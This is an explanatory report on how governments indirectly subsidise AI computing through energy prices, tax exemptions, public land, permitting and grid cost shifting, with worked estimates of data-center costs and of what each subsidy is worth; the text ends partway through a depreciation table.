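# Indirect State Subsidy of AI Compute Through Energy, Land and Permitting

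## What counts as indirect state support for AI computing

An indirect subsidy is state action that lowers a company's costs without a grant, a loan or an investment in that company. AI data centers receive a good deal of this support from governments in the United States, China and the Gulf states. Between them, these governments offer cheap electricity, waive taxes on equipment, open public land, speed up permits, and let other electricity customers pay for part of the grid equipment the data centers need. Little of this appears in any budget as spending on AI, so the total is hard to calculate and open to dispute.

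### Training runs and who pays for them

The support lowers the cost of compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. The term also refers to the amount of calculation performed. A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model. Software processes a vast body of data, mostly text in the case of a chatbot, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives a figure of around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for a recent frontier run. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. The largest run of known size as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold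 a year since 2020.

Developers divide a training run among as many as hundreds of thousands of chips so that it finishes in a reasonable time. The chips have to swap results constantly, so builders pack them close together, which creates heat. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers therefore use purpose-built sites with liquid cooling and a very large supply of power in one place. They can spread a run over several campuses, as Google DeepMind has done, but frontier training remains a key reason the biggest sites are so large, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

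A site's IT equipment is its chips, servers and networking, as distinct from its buildings, cooling and electrical plant. IT power is the electrical power this equipment draws. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment, so a campus with 1 gigawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 1.2 gigawatts in all. One gigawatt of IT power is a convenient yardstick because it is roughly what Seattle uses on average and roughly what the largest sites have reached. The biggest known AI data center in mid-2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, by Epoch AI's figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

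Several parties pay for such a campus. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually rents much of its compute. A cloud company or specialist builder buys the equipment, builds the data halls and signs the power contract. At Abilene in Texas, for example, the builder Crusoe developed the campus that OpenAI uses. The local utility builds lines and substations and recovers the cost through its customers' rates. Taxpayers cover the revenue the state gives up. A tax break on servers therefore goes first to the company that buys them, and the model developer gains only if that company then charges less. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a subsidy that reaches the user as a lower price.

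Government support goes to a data center regardless of what its owner runs there, so it is not specific to training either. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three developers, and that experiments and abandoned models used most of the rest. Finished models need still more computing to answer their users.

### The five channels

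Electricity pricing is the most familiar channel. Local governments in China have cut power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers if they use Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times story cited in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Beijing had already banned certain Nvidia chips, which use less electricity than Chinese ones, so part of the discount offsets a cost the state itself imposed.

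Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, supports them mainly through tax relief. It exempts servers, routers, chillers and backup generators from sales tax if the operator commits to minimum levels of investment and hiring. Operators reported $1.94 billion in savings for fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The exemption also covers replacement equipment. Operators have tended to replace their machines about every five years, so they can claim the exemption several times for the same campus.

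Public land has so far mattered most in American federal policy. In spring 2026, the trade publication Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* reported that the US Department of Energy had identified 16 of its own sites as suitable for rapid data center construction and wanted selected ones running by the end of 2027. Rent may be the least important part of the sites' appeal. Each is a single tract of land with energy infrastructure already in place, which could shorten the study, approval and building work needed to connect a large user or power plant to the grid (interconnection).

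On April 2, 2026, the Permitting Council admitted a QTS data center in Richmond to FAST-41, a US federal permitting program that had not previously included a data center. The program gives the agencies involved a coordinated timetable and makes their progress public, so that a developer knows when to expect an answer. It does not waive any environmental law.

Grid investment for a data center counts as indirect state support when others pay for it. Utilities in seven states from Illinois to Virginia won approval in 2024 for $4.3 billion of projects intended solely to connect data centers, and passed the cost on to their customers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025). The group campaigns on energy policy, but it drew the figure from the utilities' own filings. Companies may be starting to cover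 these costs themselves. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, pledged to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades their data centers require, and in Ohio the developer SB Energy has committed to cover $4.2 billion of new transmission for a single project, as Data Center Frontier reported.

One project can receive support through several channels at once. A data center campus on Energy Department land gets a site, a faster review and perhaps an existing power line. Valuing these three benefits separately risks counting the same time savings three times.

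### Four ways to measure it

The price gap is the difference between what a user pays for energy and what supplying it costs, or what it would fetch elsewhere. The International Energy Agency has used it for more than a decade, and IEA's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* gives the formula: the reference price less the price paid, times the units consumed. A campus whose IT equipment draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, leaving cooling aside. If power costs $60 per megawatt-hour to supply and the campus pays $50 (both prices are made up for the example), then:

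($60 − $50) × 8.76 million = $87.6 million a year.

The hard part of the calculation is choosing the reference price. In *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2022), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated such support for a sample of aluminium, steel, cement and other energy-hungry firms. The total for 2010–20 was $63 billion on the low estimate and $155 billion on the high one. For electricity, the estimate depends heavily on whether a fair price must cover only the supplier's running costs or also a normal return on its power plants.

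Forgone revenue is tax that a government would have collected under its ordinary rules but waived. The analyst multiplies the exempt purchases by the tax rate that would otherwise apply. For Virginia in fiscal 2025, taking the rate that the reported totals imply:

$33.18 billion × 5.85% = $1.94 billion.

The method assumes that companies would have bought the same equipment in the same place at the full tax rate, which is central to the dispute over sales tax exemptions.

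Cost shifting means charging other electricity customers for equipment or capacity built to serve data centers. Single connections often cost between $25 million and $100 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills*. Suppose one costs $100 million and the data center repays $20 million of that through its own bills:

$100 million − $20 million = $80 million shifted.

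The $4.3 billion for the seven states is a gross figure because it doesn't subtract the transmission charges that data centers pay. The net amount can be negative where the grid has spare capacity, since a large new customer helps pay for existing wires. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which growth in a state's electricity demand was associated with lower average retail prices.

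The price gap can miss cost shifting. The IEA sets its reference price for electricity at the average cost of producing and delivering it, with no allowance for building new capacity. A data center that pays the average price therefore shows no gap, even if the utility has to build an expensive new plant to serve it and everyone's bills go up. Support can also be counted twice. If a utility gives a campus a discount and recovers the money from households, the same dollars appear as both a price gap and cost shifting.

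The value of time saved is the hardest of these to pin down. Time to power runs from a project's approval to its first running chips, and permits can add months before that clock even starts. A delay at the planning stage pushes back both the spending and the earnings, so its cost depends on the project's life-cycle value, meaning the present value of everything the data center is expected to earn, less everything it costs. Take a campus with a life-cycle value of $10 billion and an investor who wants 10% a year. Six months saved are then worth roughly:

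$10 billion × 10% × 0.5 = $500 million.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the cost of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene will need about $32 billion of construction and equipment. If an owner spent all of that and then waited six months for a grid connection, the financing alone would cost $1.6 billion at the same 10%, not counting the value the chips would lose as better ones came out. But getting a permit six months early is worth nothing if late transformers hold up the project anyway.

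### Telling a subsidy from a natural advantage

A low electricity price is not necessarily a subsidy. A solar farm in a desert with strong sun and empty land can produce electricity at low cost, and a data center that pays that cost plus a normal profit receives no subsidy through the price, though there could still be one further up the chain, such as a cheap state loan to the solar farm. Similarly, the OECD points out that low power tariffs in China's western provinces do not necessarily imply a subsidy, because Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia have cheap coal and Inner Mongolia lacks the lines to send much of its power elsewhere. But the OECD also found that particular firms received discounts from the market price, which are subsidies whatever local coal costs. For example, a state-owned aluminium producer in Qinghai told bond investors that in 2016 it bought electricity at 0.28 yuan per kilowatt-hour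 when the market price was 0.33.

Gas is a harder case. A state company might sell gas to a domestic power plant for $3 per million British thermal units when it could export it for $8 after paying freight. The sale may well cover the cost of production, and no money leaves the treasury. Under the IEA's method, the $5 difference still counts as support because the state chose to forgo that income. The benchmark price is higher for net importers because the method adds freight to the world price instead of subtracting it. The OECD listed the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait among net gas importers in 2022.

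Energy-rich governments dispute that selling energy at home for less than its export value is a subsidy. They argue that their resources are a natural advantage like any other, which they may share with their own industry. Trade negotiators have partly accepted this argument. When Saudi Arabia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2005, it promised only that its sellers of natural gas liquids would recover their full costs and make a profit. By that standard, much of the Gulf's cheap energy counts as unsubsidized. Export value seems the better standard for valuing support, since a state that sells gas for $3 when it could get $8 abroad gives up as much money as one that writes a $5 check. But this standard only works if the gas can be exported. Without a spare pipeline or liquefaction plant, the fair comparison is with what another domestic buyer would pay. According to *Revisiting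 energy subsidy calculations*, Saudi gas has in the past sold for less than even its domestic value, at $1.25 per million British thermal units.

It also matters who else gets the same treatment. The WTO's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government or public body that benefits the recipient. Uncollected tax counts as a financial contribution, and so do goods and services other than general infrastructure. A highway or regional power line open to everyone therefore falls outside the definition, but a transformer on a data center's own property would be hard to describe as general infrastructure. Other countries can act against a subsidy only if it is specific, meaning limited to certain companies or industries by law or in practice.

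Faster permits fit awkwardly into this scheme because the government provides neither money nor goods, but the specificity test is still useful. A government favors AI computing if it shortens environmental reviews only for data centers, but not if it shortens them for factories and housing as well, since AI companies then gain along with everyone else. American policy in April 2026 included both approaches. The White House issued guidance for all industries on skipping unnecessary layers of review, while the Permitting Council tied its decision on the QTS project to a 2025 executive order about data centers. A rule that is general on paper can also mainly benefit a few companies. Under the WTO text, specificity can therefore depend on whether certain companies are the predominant users or receive disproportionately large amounts, and new grid rules for "large loads" might well meet that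 description.

Critics of the industry use a much broader definition. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* lists the immediate 100% write-off for equipment among the subsidies to data centers, although businesses of all kinds can use it. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) also counts low corporate tax rates, government contracts and weak antitrust enforcement, and calculates that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. That sum covers everything the three companies do, including advertising and office software, so it cannot be used as an estimate of support for computing. But the critics have a point about the write-off, because it makes chips cheaper to own even if other businesses get it too, and developers consider their own costs when deciding how large a model to train. General measures should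 therefore be included but listed separately.

### What the support might change

If a government takes $1 billion off the cost of a 1-gigawatt campus that the owner would have built there anyway, and the owner charges customers the same rent, the only effect is to make the owner $1 billion richer. The support may instead decide which of two places the owner builds in. This is plausible for data centers because distance to users hardly matters for most AI work. A signal crosses a continent in milliseconds, while a model takes some ten seconds to write a long answer. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment under the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it, but their estimate doesn't show how much of it would have gone to Ohio or Texas instead. The share of supported investment that would not have happened at all without the support is its additionality,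 which could be far lower for the world as a whole than for any one state.

The remaining possibility is that cheaper or earlier compute leads a developer to train a bigger model than it otherwise would. Every developer has a limit on the size of a training run, beyond which it expects extra compute to cost more than it earns. Support moves that limit only if the saving reaches the developer and is large enough to matter relative to the run's other costs. Ostrovsky notes that energy is a small expense next to hardware, and that operators who are prepared to pay for the chips will probably pay for the power as well. On that view, a discount on electricity would do little to change the size of a run. Tax relief on chips, or a campus that opens a year sooner, would be more likely to change it.

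## What AI computing costs, and which costs matter most

How much a power discount matters depends on the campus owner's other costs. The baseline here is Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is due to use chips that probably belong to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 1,000 megawatts of IT power there in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. In late November 2026, it listed no capacity as running and the first 200 megawatts as due in December.

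The $37.9 billion is an estimate, not a figure from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to every site in its database, regardless of location or chip type. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. The estimate therefore can't show whether a site costs less in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, but it is adequate as a yardstick, and the difference may be small. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States and found similar totals.

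### From purchase price to yearly cost

To compare a purchase price with an annual power bill, an analyst spreads the price over the years the equipment will be in use. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write off IT equipment over 4 years and everything else over 15. They put IT equipment at around 70% of capital cost. For an American site they assume a PUE of 1.15 and a power price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $75 per megawatt-hour. With those assumptions, the baseline works out as follows:

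| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $37.9 billion × 70% ÷ 4 years | $6.63 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical plant | $37.9 billion × 30% ÷ 15 years | $0.76 billion |
| Electricity | 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 1.15 × $75 per MWh | $0.76 billion |
| Total | | $8.15 billion |

Capital cost is about $7.4 billion a year and electricity $0.76 billion, so electricity is about 9% of the total before financing costs. This estimate combines a capital cost projected for Abu Dhabi with an electricity price from the United States. It also assumes that the equipment draws full power every hour of the year, which overstates electricity's share.

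IT equipment is 70% of the purchase price but 81% of the yearly cost, because the owner has to replace it much sooner than the building. A 10% discount on the equipment would save $663 million a year, compared with $76 million for the same discount on electricity.

Estimates of IT equipment's share of capital cost run from about two thirds to four fifths. Epoch AI's current split works out to 68%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite estimates from Bank of America, of 80% for current sites and 84% for those with Nvidia's Rubin chips, and from McKinsey, of 66%. McKinsey's figure may be lower because it includes data centers that don't run AI. Electricity's share of the baseline's yearly cost changes little with the estimate used. It is 8.5% if IT equipment is 80% of capital cost, and 9.6% if it is 66%. Land is around 1% of capital cost.

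The total is less settled than the split, partly because analysts mean different things by a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave an earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI estimates that a site's IT power is 1.14 times its server power, which makes the earlier figure equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The estimate has therefore barely changed, although the earlier figure looks much higher.

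The research firm Bernstein estimates higher costs. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports Bernstein's June 2026 estimate of about $47 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, made up of $32.3 billion for the server racks and $15 billion for the facility. Bernstein counts the power of the whole site, of which the racks use about 78%. By October, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026), it had cut its estimate for one rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage. Its range was then $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the chips. If Bernstein was still counting whole-site power in October, these estimates are 15% to 32% above Epoch AI's figure on the same basis, which is typically $30 billion, even though they look close to the baseline. At the upper end, electricity's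 share of the baseline's yearly cost would drop to about 7%.

Cost per gigawatt also differs from cost per unit of compute. Epoch AI expects the last 800 megawatts at Stargate UAE to do about 75% more computing per watt than the first 200, because the chips will be newer, but assumes the same price per watt for both.

### Varying chip life and the power price

The 4-year chip life and the 7.5-cent power price are the assumptions most open to challenge. The table shows the baseline's yearly cost for other values of each, with electricity's share in brackets.

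| Chip life | 5 cents per kWh | 7.5 cents per kWh | 15 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.1 billion (5%) | $10.4 billion (7%) | $11.1 billion (14%) |
| 4 years | $7.9 billion (6%) | $8.1 billion (9%) | $8.9 billion (17%) |
| 6 years | $5.7 billion (9%) | $5.9 billion (13%) | $6.7 billion (23%) |

Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $100 million a year to the cost of power. Chip life affects total cost much more. Replacing the chips after three years instead of four adds $2.2 billion a year, and keeping them for a fifth year saves $1.3 billion a year. Keeping them about six months beyond the fourth year would save as much as getting all the electricity free.

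Investors disagree about how long AI chips last. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that the biggest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they assume their chips will last too long. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, a note on the accounts of the large cloud companies, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates of chip life are unreasonable. Rajgopal argues that the fact that a chip still works does not show that the accounting is right or that the investment pays. The lifespan that matters for the cost of compute is how long a chip earns enough to justify its place in the data center, which depends on how quickly better chips arrive. Four years is a mid-range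 assumption, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe replacement every three to six years.

In the baseline, IT equipment costs nearly nine times as much per year as electricity, and other analysts also find that equipment costs several times as much as power. The investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, puts the ratio at about seven to one. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) estimates that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, and adds that power would still cost substantially less than compute if the price of power tripled. Bernstein's June figures give the lowest ratio, about six to one, but they assume a high power price of 15 cents and a 6-year life for the whole site.

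Cooling matters less, since raising the baseline's PUE from 1.15 to 1.4 would add $164 million a year, about 2% of the total. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for large cloud companies' sites and 1.4 for all others. Annual averages tend to be lower, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025.

### Adding the cost of money

The baseline leaves out financing. An owner who spends $37.9 billion has to pay interest on it or give up what the money would have earned elsewhere. The standard way to include this is a capital recovery factor, which turns a purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover both the price and the return on it. For a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is:

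r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a rate of 6% a year above inflation for big technology companies. The factor is then 0.2886 for 4 years and 0.1030 for 15:

$26.53 billion × 0.2886 = $7.66 billion a year

$11.37 billion × 0.1030 = $1.17 billion a year

Financing adds $1.44 billion a year, which raises capital cost from $7.39 billion to $8.83 billion and lowers electricity's share of the total to 8%. Financing costs nearly twice as much as electricity. For a company that borrows at a higher rate, such as 10%, it would cost about $2.5 billion a year.

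Epoch AI's separate model of a 1-gigawatt American site, which includes financing, puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. It assumes a power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average. Those inputs imply a power bill of roughly $590 million, or 7% of the total. Each year the model counts 24% of the servers' purchase price as a cost, including interest. A 4-year life would give 25% even without interest, so Epoch AI must be assuming that chips last longer than that. With a 3-year life the total would be about $13 billion, and with a 7-year life $7 billion. Epoch AI also sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data center equipment, so its $8.5 billion is the owner's cost after one of the largest American subsidies.

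### A check against one training run

The baseline covers a whole campus, which does many things besides training. A single run gives an independent check. xAI trained its model Grok 4 on Nvidia H100 chips, a generation now several years old, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours. Each chip can draw 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and losses, then takes three quarters of the result, since equipment in training rarely draws its maximum. The answer is about 310 gigawatt-hours. At the baseline's power price:

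310 million kWh × $0.075 = $23 million

Epoch AI estimates the cost of the run at $490 million, based on a rental price of around $2 per chip-hour. That makes electricity about 5% of the cost, or roughly 9 cents per chip-hour.

Most of the gap between this 5% and the baseline's 9% arises because the baseline assumes full power at all times and omits financing, which a rental price has to cover. If the baseline's equipment draws three quarters of its maximum power and the owner pays 6% for financing, electricity's share drops to 6%.

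xAI probably paid more than 7.5 cents, because it mainly ran the site on mobile gas turbines. Epoch AI allows for a range of 8 to 20 cents in a second calculation, which adds power to the value the chips lose during the run and also arrives at $490 million. At 20 cents, electricity would cost $62 million, or 13% of the total. Estimates of the chip-hours are themselves uncertain, since they rest on vague public statements by xAI. They also cover only the final run and not the experiments before it, which, as Ostrovsky's figures for other developers suggest, may have used several times as much compute. On the other hand, the run is small next to the baseline campus. Epoch AI expects the finished Stargate UAE to have the computing capacity of about 2 million H100s, enough to supply 246 million chip-hours in five days.

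Electricity made up a similar share of costs for earlier models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for frontier models published up to the end of 2023. When the study also counted experiments and research staff for four of the models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, energy's share fell to between 2% and 6%, while staff made up 29% to 49%. The most expensive final training run, for GPT-4, cost only about $40 million in hardware wear and energy, so the study is useful as history but not as a guide to current costs.

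### What changes the value of a whole project

Yearly costs leave out the time a project takes and the income it earns. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that includes both. It covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the UAE, India, South Korea and Australia. It does not cover China or Saudi Arabia.

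In the model, a large technology company builds the site with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips. It earns $10 for each hour of a chip's time, and customers use the chips 70% of the time. The price falls each year as newer chips come out, until the owner replaces the whole set after four years. The model covers twelve years. It subtracts equipment, construction, power, maintenance, staff and taxes, and discounts everything at 6% a year. It also adds a terminal value for what the site would still be worth at the end, set at eight times average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

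The model also requires an assumption about when the site gets power. In one scenario, the owner waits for a grid connection. In the other, the owner runs gas turbines or engines on the site until the connection arrives. The published results average the two scenarios. The site reaches full capacity a year after it starts operating.

An American site has an estimated life-cycle value of about $10 billion. The next table lists how much of that value the owner would lose under various changes. The last column multiplies each loss by ten to estimate the loss for a 1-gigawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this scaling reasonable because most costs grow in proportion to the amount of IT equipment.

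| Change | Loss at 100 MW ($ million) | Loss at 1 GW ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 | 8.8 |
| One-year delay | 543 | 5.4 |
| 6-month delay | 353 | 3.5 |
| 3-month delay | 178 | 1.8 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.4 |
| Electricity price rises 50% | 221 | 2.2 |
| Electricity price rises 25% | 110 | 1.1 |
| Turbine cost doubles (on-site power only) | 168 | 1.7 |
| Natural gas cost doubles (on-site power only) | 20 | 0.2 |
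| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 | 0.6 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4 |
| No bonus depreciation | 61 | 0.6 |
| 20% tariff on Taiwan-assembled servers | 172 | 1.7 |
| 5% tariff on Taiwan-assembled servers | 43 | 0.4 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American power price to avoid a year's delay in getting a permit or grid connection. State tax incentives are worth a little over 60% as much as avoiding that delay. Bonus depreciation, the immediate write-off for equipment, is worth far less because it mostly changes when the company pays tax, not how much. The tariff figures assume that buyers bear 60% of the tariff.

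Demand matters more than any of these except the 18-month delay. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, or roughly $850 million, because most costs stay the same when prices rise and nearly all the extra income is profit. A state that guaranteed a site well-paying customers could therefore do more for its owner than one that halved its power bill.

### How far to trust the model

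The losses from delay are not proportional to time. The first six months cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million, and the six after that $334 million. This unevenness is an artifact of the model, which, according to the methodological appendix, discounts money by whole years. One extra month of delay can push the purchase of the chips into the next year, and the model treats the owner as having kept billions of dollars for a full extra year. For a 100-megawatt site with about $2.65 billion of IT equipment, postponing the purchase by a year at 6% saves about $150 million. Without that saving, a one-year delay would cost around $700 million, about twice as much as a six-month delay. A range of $45 million to $59 million per month covers all four rows and is safer to use than the figure from any single row.

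These figures assume that the owner can put off buying the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive near the end of construction, but that fixed delivery schedules could leave the chips sitting in warehouses. If chips have a 4-year life, those for a 100-megawatt site lose about $55 million of value a month whether or not they are running, so a delay that leaves them in storage could cost about twice as much.

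The loss from a one-year delay is close to a year's interest on the whole life-cycle value:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million

In the model, a one-year delay causes a loss of $543 million. That loss rises and falls with the $10 billion, which depends heavily on revenue, while the cost of more expensive electricity depends on how much power the site uses. By the model's ratios, if revenue were only 11% lower (a starting price of about $8.90 per chip-hour instead of $10), the loss from a one-year delay would fall to $441 million, the same as the loss from a doubled electricity price.

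The $10 figure is a judgment. In May 2026, the lowest advertised price for renting one of these chips without a long contract was $10.50 an hour, from the cloud company CoreWeave. The biggest cloud companies can often charge more than a firm like CoreWeave, but large customers on multi-year contracts pay less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the Abilene campus at 100,000 GB200 chips and a little over 200 megawatts, and Epoch AI rates the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE as equal to 253,000 H100s. One of the newer chips is therefore worth roughly 2.5 of the old ones, and $10 an hour is about $4 per H100-equivalent, twice the rental price that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Prices may have risen since xAI trained that model, and newer chips have other advantages, but a large developer with a long contract could well be paying less than $8.90. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that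 money spent on subsidizing data centers' electricity is "likely to be money wasted", which is safest to assume if compute remains as profitable as they expect.

The terminal value, or assumed sale price, is another weakness. It is set at eight years' earnings, which are worth about four years' earnings today when discounted over twelve years at 6%. The twelve years of operation are worth about 8.4 years' earnings when discounted the same way, so roughly a third of the site's value before capital costs and tax comes from a sale in the late 2030s. The earnings measure also leaves out the cost of replacing the chips, which any buyer would have to pay every four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise caution about the life-cycle value for this reason. They also calculated the rate of return over the twelve years alone, and it too was far more sensitive to revenue than to location or costs.

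Scaling the results to the baseline adds some error. Revenue of nearly $200 million a month, at $10 per chip-hour and 70% use, implies about 39,000 chips, which would draw around 80 megawatts at Abilene's ratio of power to chips. The model's 100 megawatts therefore seems to be the power supplied to the whole site, not just to IT equipment. If so, a campus with 1 gigawatt of IT power is about 11.5 times as large as the modeled site, and the figures in the table's last column are about 15% too low.

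For the size of training runs, the model's most important assumption is that a site sells chip-hours. When a company uses its own chips, the model values that use at the rent the company could have charged others. It does not include what a larger AI model would earn, or what a developer would lose if a rival released a better one first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that delay also hurts developers competitively, since stronger AI models bring in more customers and help build the next generation, but they leave this out of the calculation. The table's losses from delay are therefore probably too low for a developer with nowhere else to train. A developer that can rent chips elsewhere while it waits might lose very little, and most of the $543 million would fall on the owner of the unfinished site.

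## Valuing tax relief in the United States

Losing its state tax incentives would cost the 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model $338 million, nearly as much as a six-month delay. The main incentive is an exemption from sales tax, which most states charge as a percentage of the purchase price. States charge a matching use tax on goods brought in from elsewhere, so an operator can't avoid the tax by ordering its servers from Oregon, which has no sales tax. The federal government also lets operators write off equipment faster, and some counties and cities give property tax relief.

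### How the server exemption works

An operator usually has to sign an agreement with the state promising investment and jobs. In Virginia it must invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's annual financial report. Suppliers then leave the tax off their invoices. Virginia's exemption expires in 2035, but the largest investors can extend it to 2040 or 2050, according to *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, by the law firm Venable.

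Some states reserve their best tax terms for the largest data centers. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026), a state-by-state comparison for the National Taxpayers Union, describes two tiers in Texas. A $200 million investment earns an exemption from state tax for at least 10 years. A $500 million investment with at least 20 megawatts of transmission capacity earns a 20-year exemption from both state and local tax. In August 2025, Florida raised its minimum IT power requirement from 15 megawatts to 100, which rules out most data centers that don't do AI or cloud computing on a very large scale.

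The baseline campus has $26.53 billion of IT equipment. At a combined state and local rate of 7%, the exemption on the first set is worth:

$26.53 billion × 7% = $1.86 billion

The saving depends on the local tax rate. At Virginia's 5.85%, it would be $1.55 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking* gives a combined state and county rate of 7.25% for Licking County, Ohio, where Amazon, Meta and Google have sites. At that rate, the saving would be $1.92 billion.

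Factory machinery often lasts several decades, but an AI campus would owe the tax again each time it replaced its chips. The next table assumes a 4-year chip life, an exemption that stays in force, and the same equipment price at each replacement. It discounts later savings at 6% a year, the Carnegie rate.

| Purchase | Tax avoided ($ billion) | Value today ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First set of IT equipment | 1.86 | 1.86 |
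| Replacement after 4 years | 1.86 | 1.47 |
| Replacement after 8 years | 1.86 | 1.17 |
| Total over 12 years | 5.57 | 4.49 |

Spread over four years, the exemption saves $464 million a year, about 60% of the baseline's power bill.

These figures look hard to square with Carnegie's, which come to $3.4 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. The $1.86 billion covers one purchase, however, and the Carnegie model covers twelve years and three sets of chips. The model also subtracts income tax. Sales tax is a deductible business cost, so a company that avoids $1 of it loses a deduction worth 21 cents at the federal corporate rate:

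$4.49 billion × (1 − 21%) = $3.55 billion

That is slightly above Carnegie's figure, but within about 5% of it. If the model's 100 megawatts is the power of the whole site, as its revenue suggests, the result drops to about $3.1 billion, slightly below Carnegie's figure. This is only a rough check, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues may have used a different tax rate or counted other state incentives.

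The tax looks much more damaging in Walczak's model for the Tax Foundation, a research group. He modeled a data center with $1 billion of capital investment, $220 million of yearly revenue and $33 million of profit. Without an exemption, it would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. Scaled to the baseline's $37.9 billion, those amounts are $2.2 billion and about $370 million a year, broadly in line with the figures above. But $9.7 million is 29% of that data center's profit, while in the Carnegie model, losing state incentives reduces the site's value by only 3.4%.

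The two models have similar tax burdens but differ in how much the sites earn. A $33 million profit on $1 billion is a 3.3% return, and few investors would build an AI campus for that. The exemption matters far more to an operator with thin margins than to one that can rent out its chips for $10 an hour.

### Writing off equipment in the first year

Companies ordinarily deduct the cost of servers from their taxable profit over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct it all at once. Robinson (2026) explains in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the full first-year write-off for equipment from January 2025. The write-off covers servers and networking gear.

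The company saves the same total tax either way, so it gains only by having the money sooner. The table applies the ordinary five-year schedule to $100 of servers, with a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 8%. The schedule covers six tax years because it treats equipment as bought halfway through the first.

| Tax year | Deduction | Tax saved | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
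| 2 | $32.00 | $6.72 | $6.22 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $4.03 | $3.46 |
| 4 | $11.52 | $2.42 | $1.92 |
| 5 | $11.52 | $2.42 | $1.78 |
| 6 | $5.76 | $1.21 | $0.82 |
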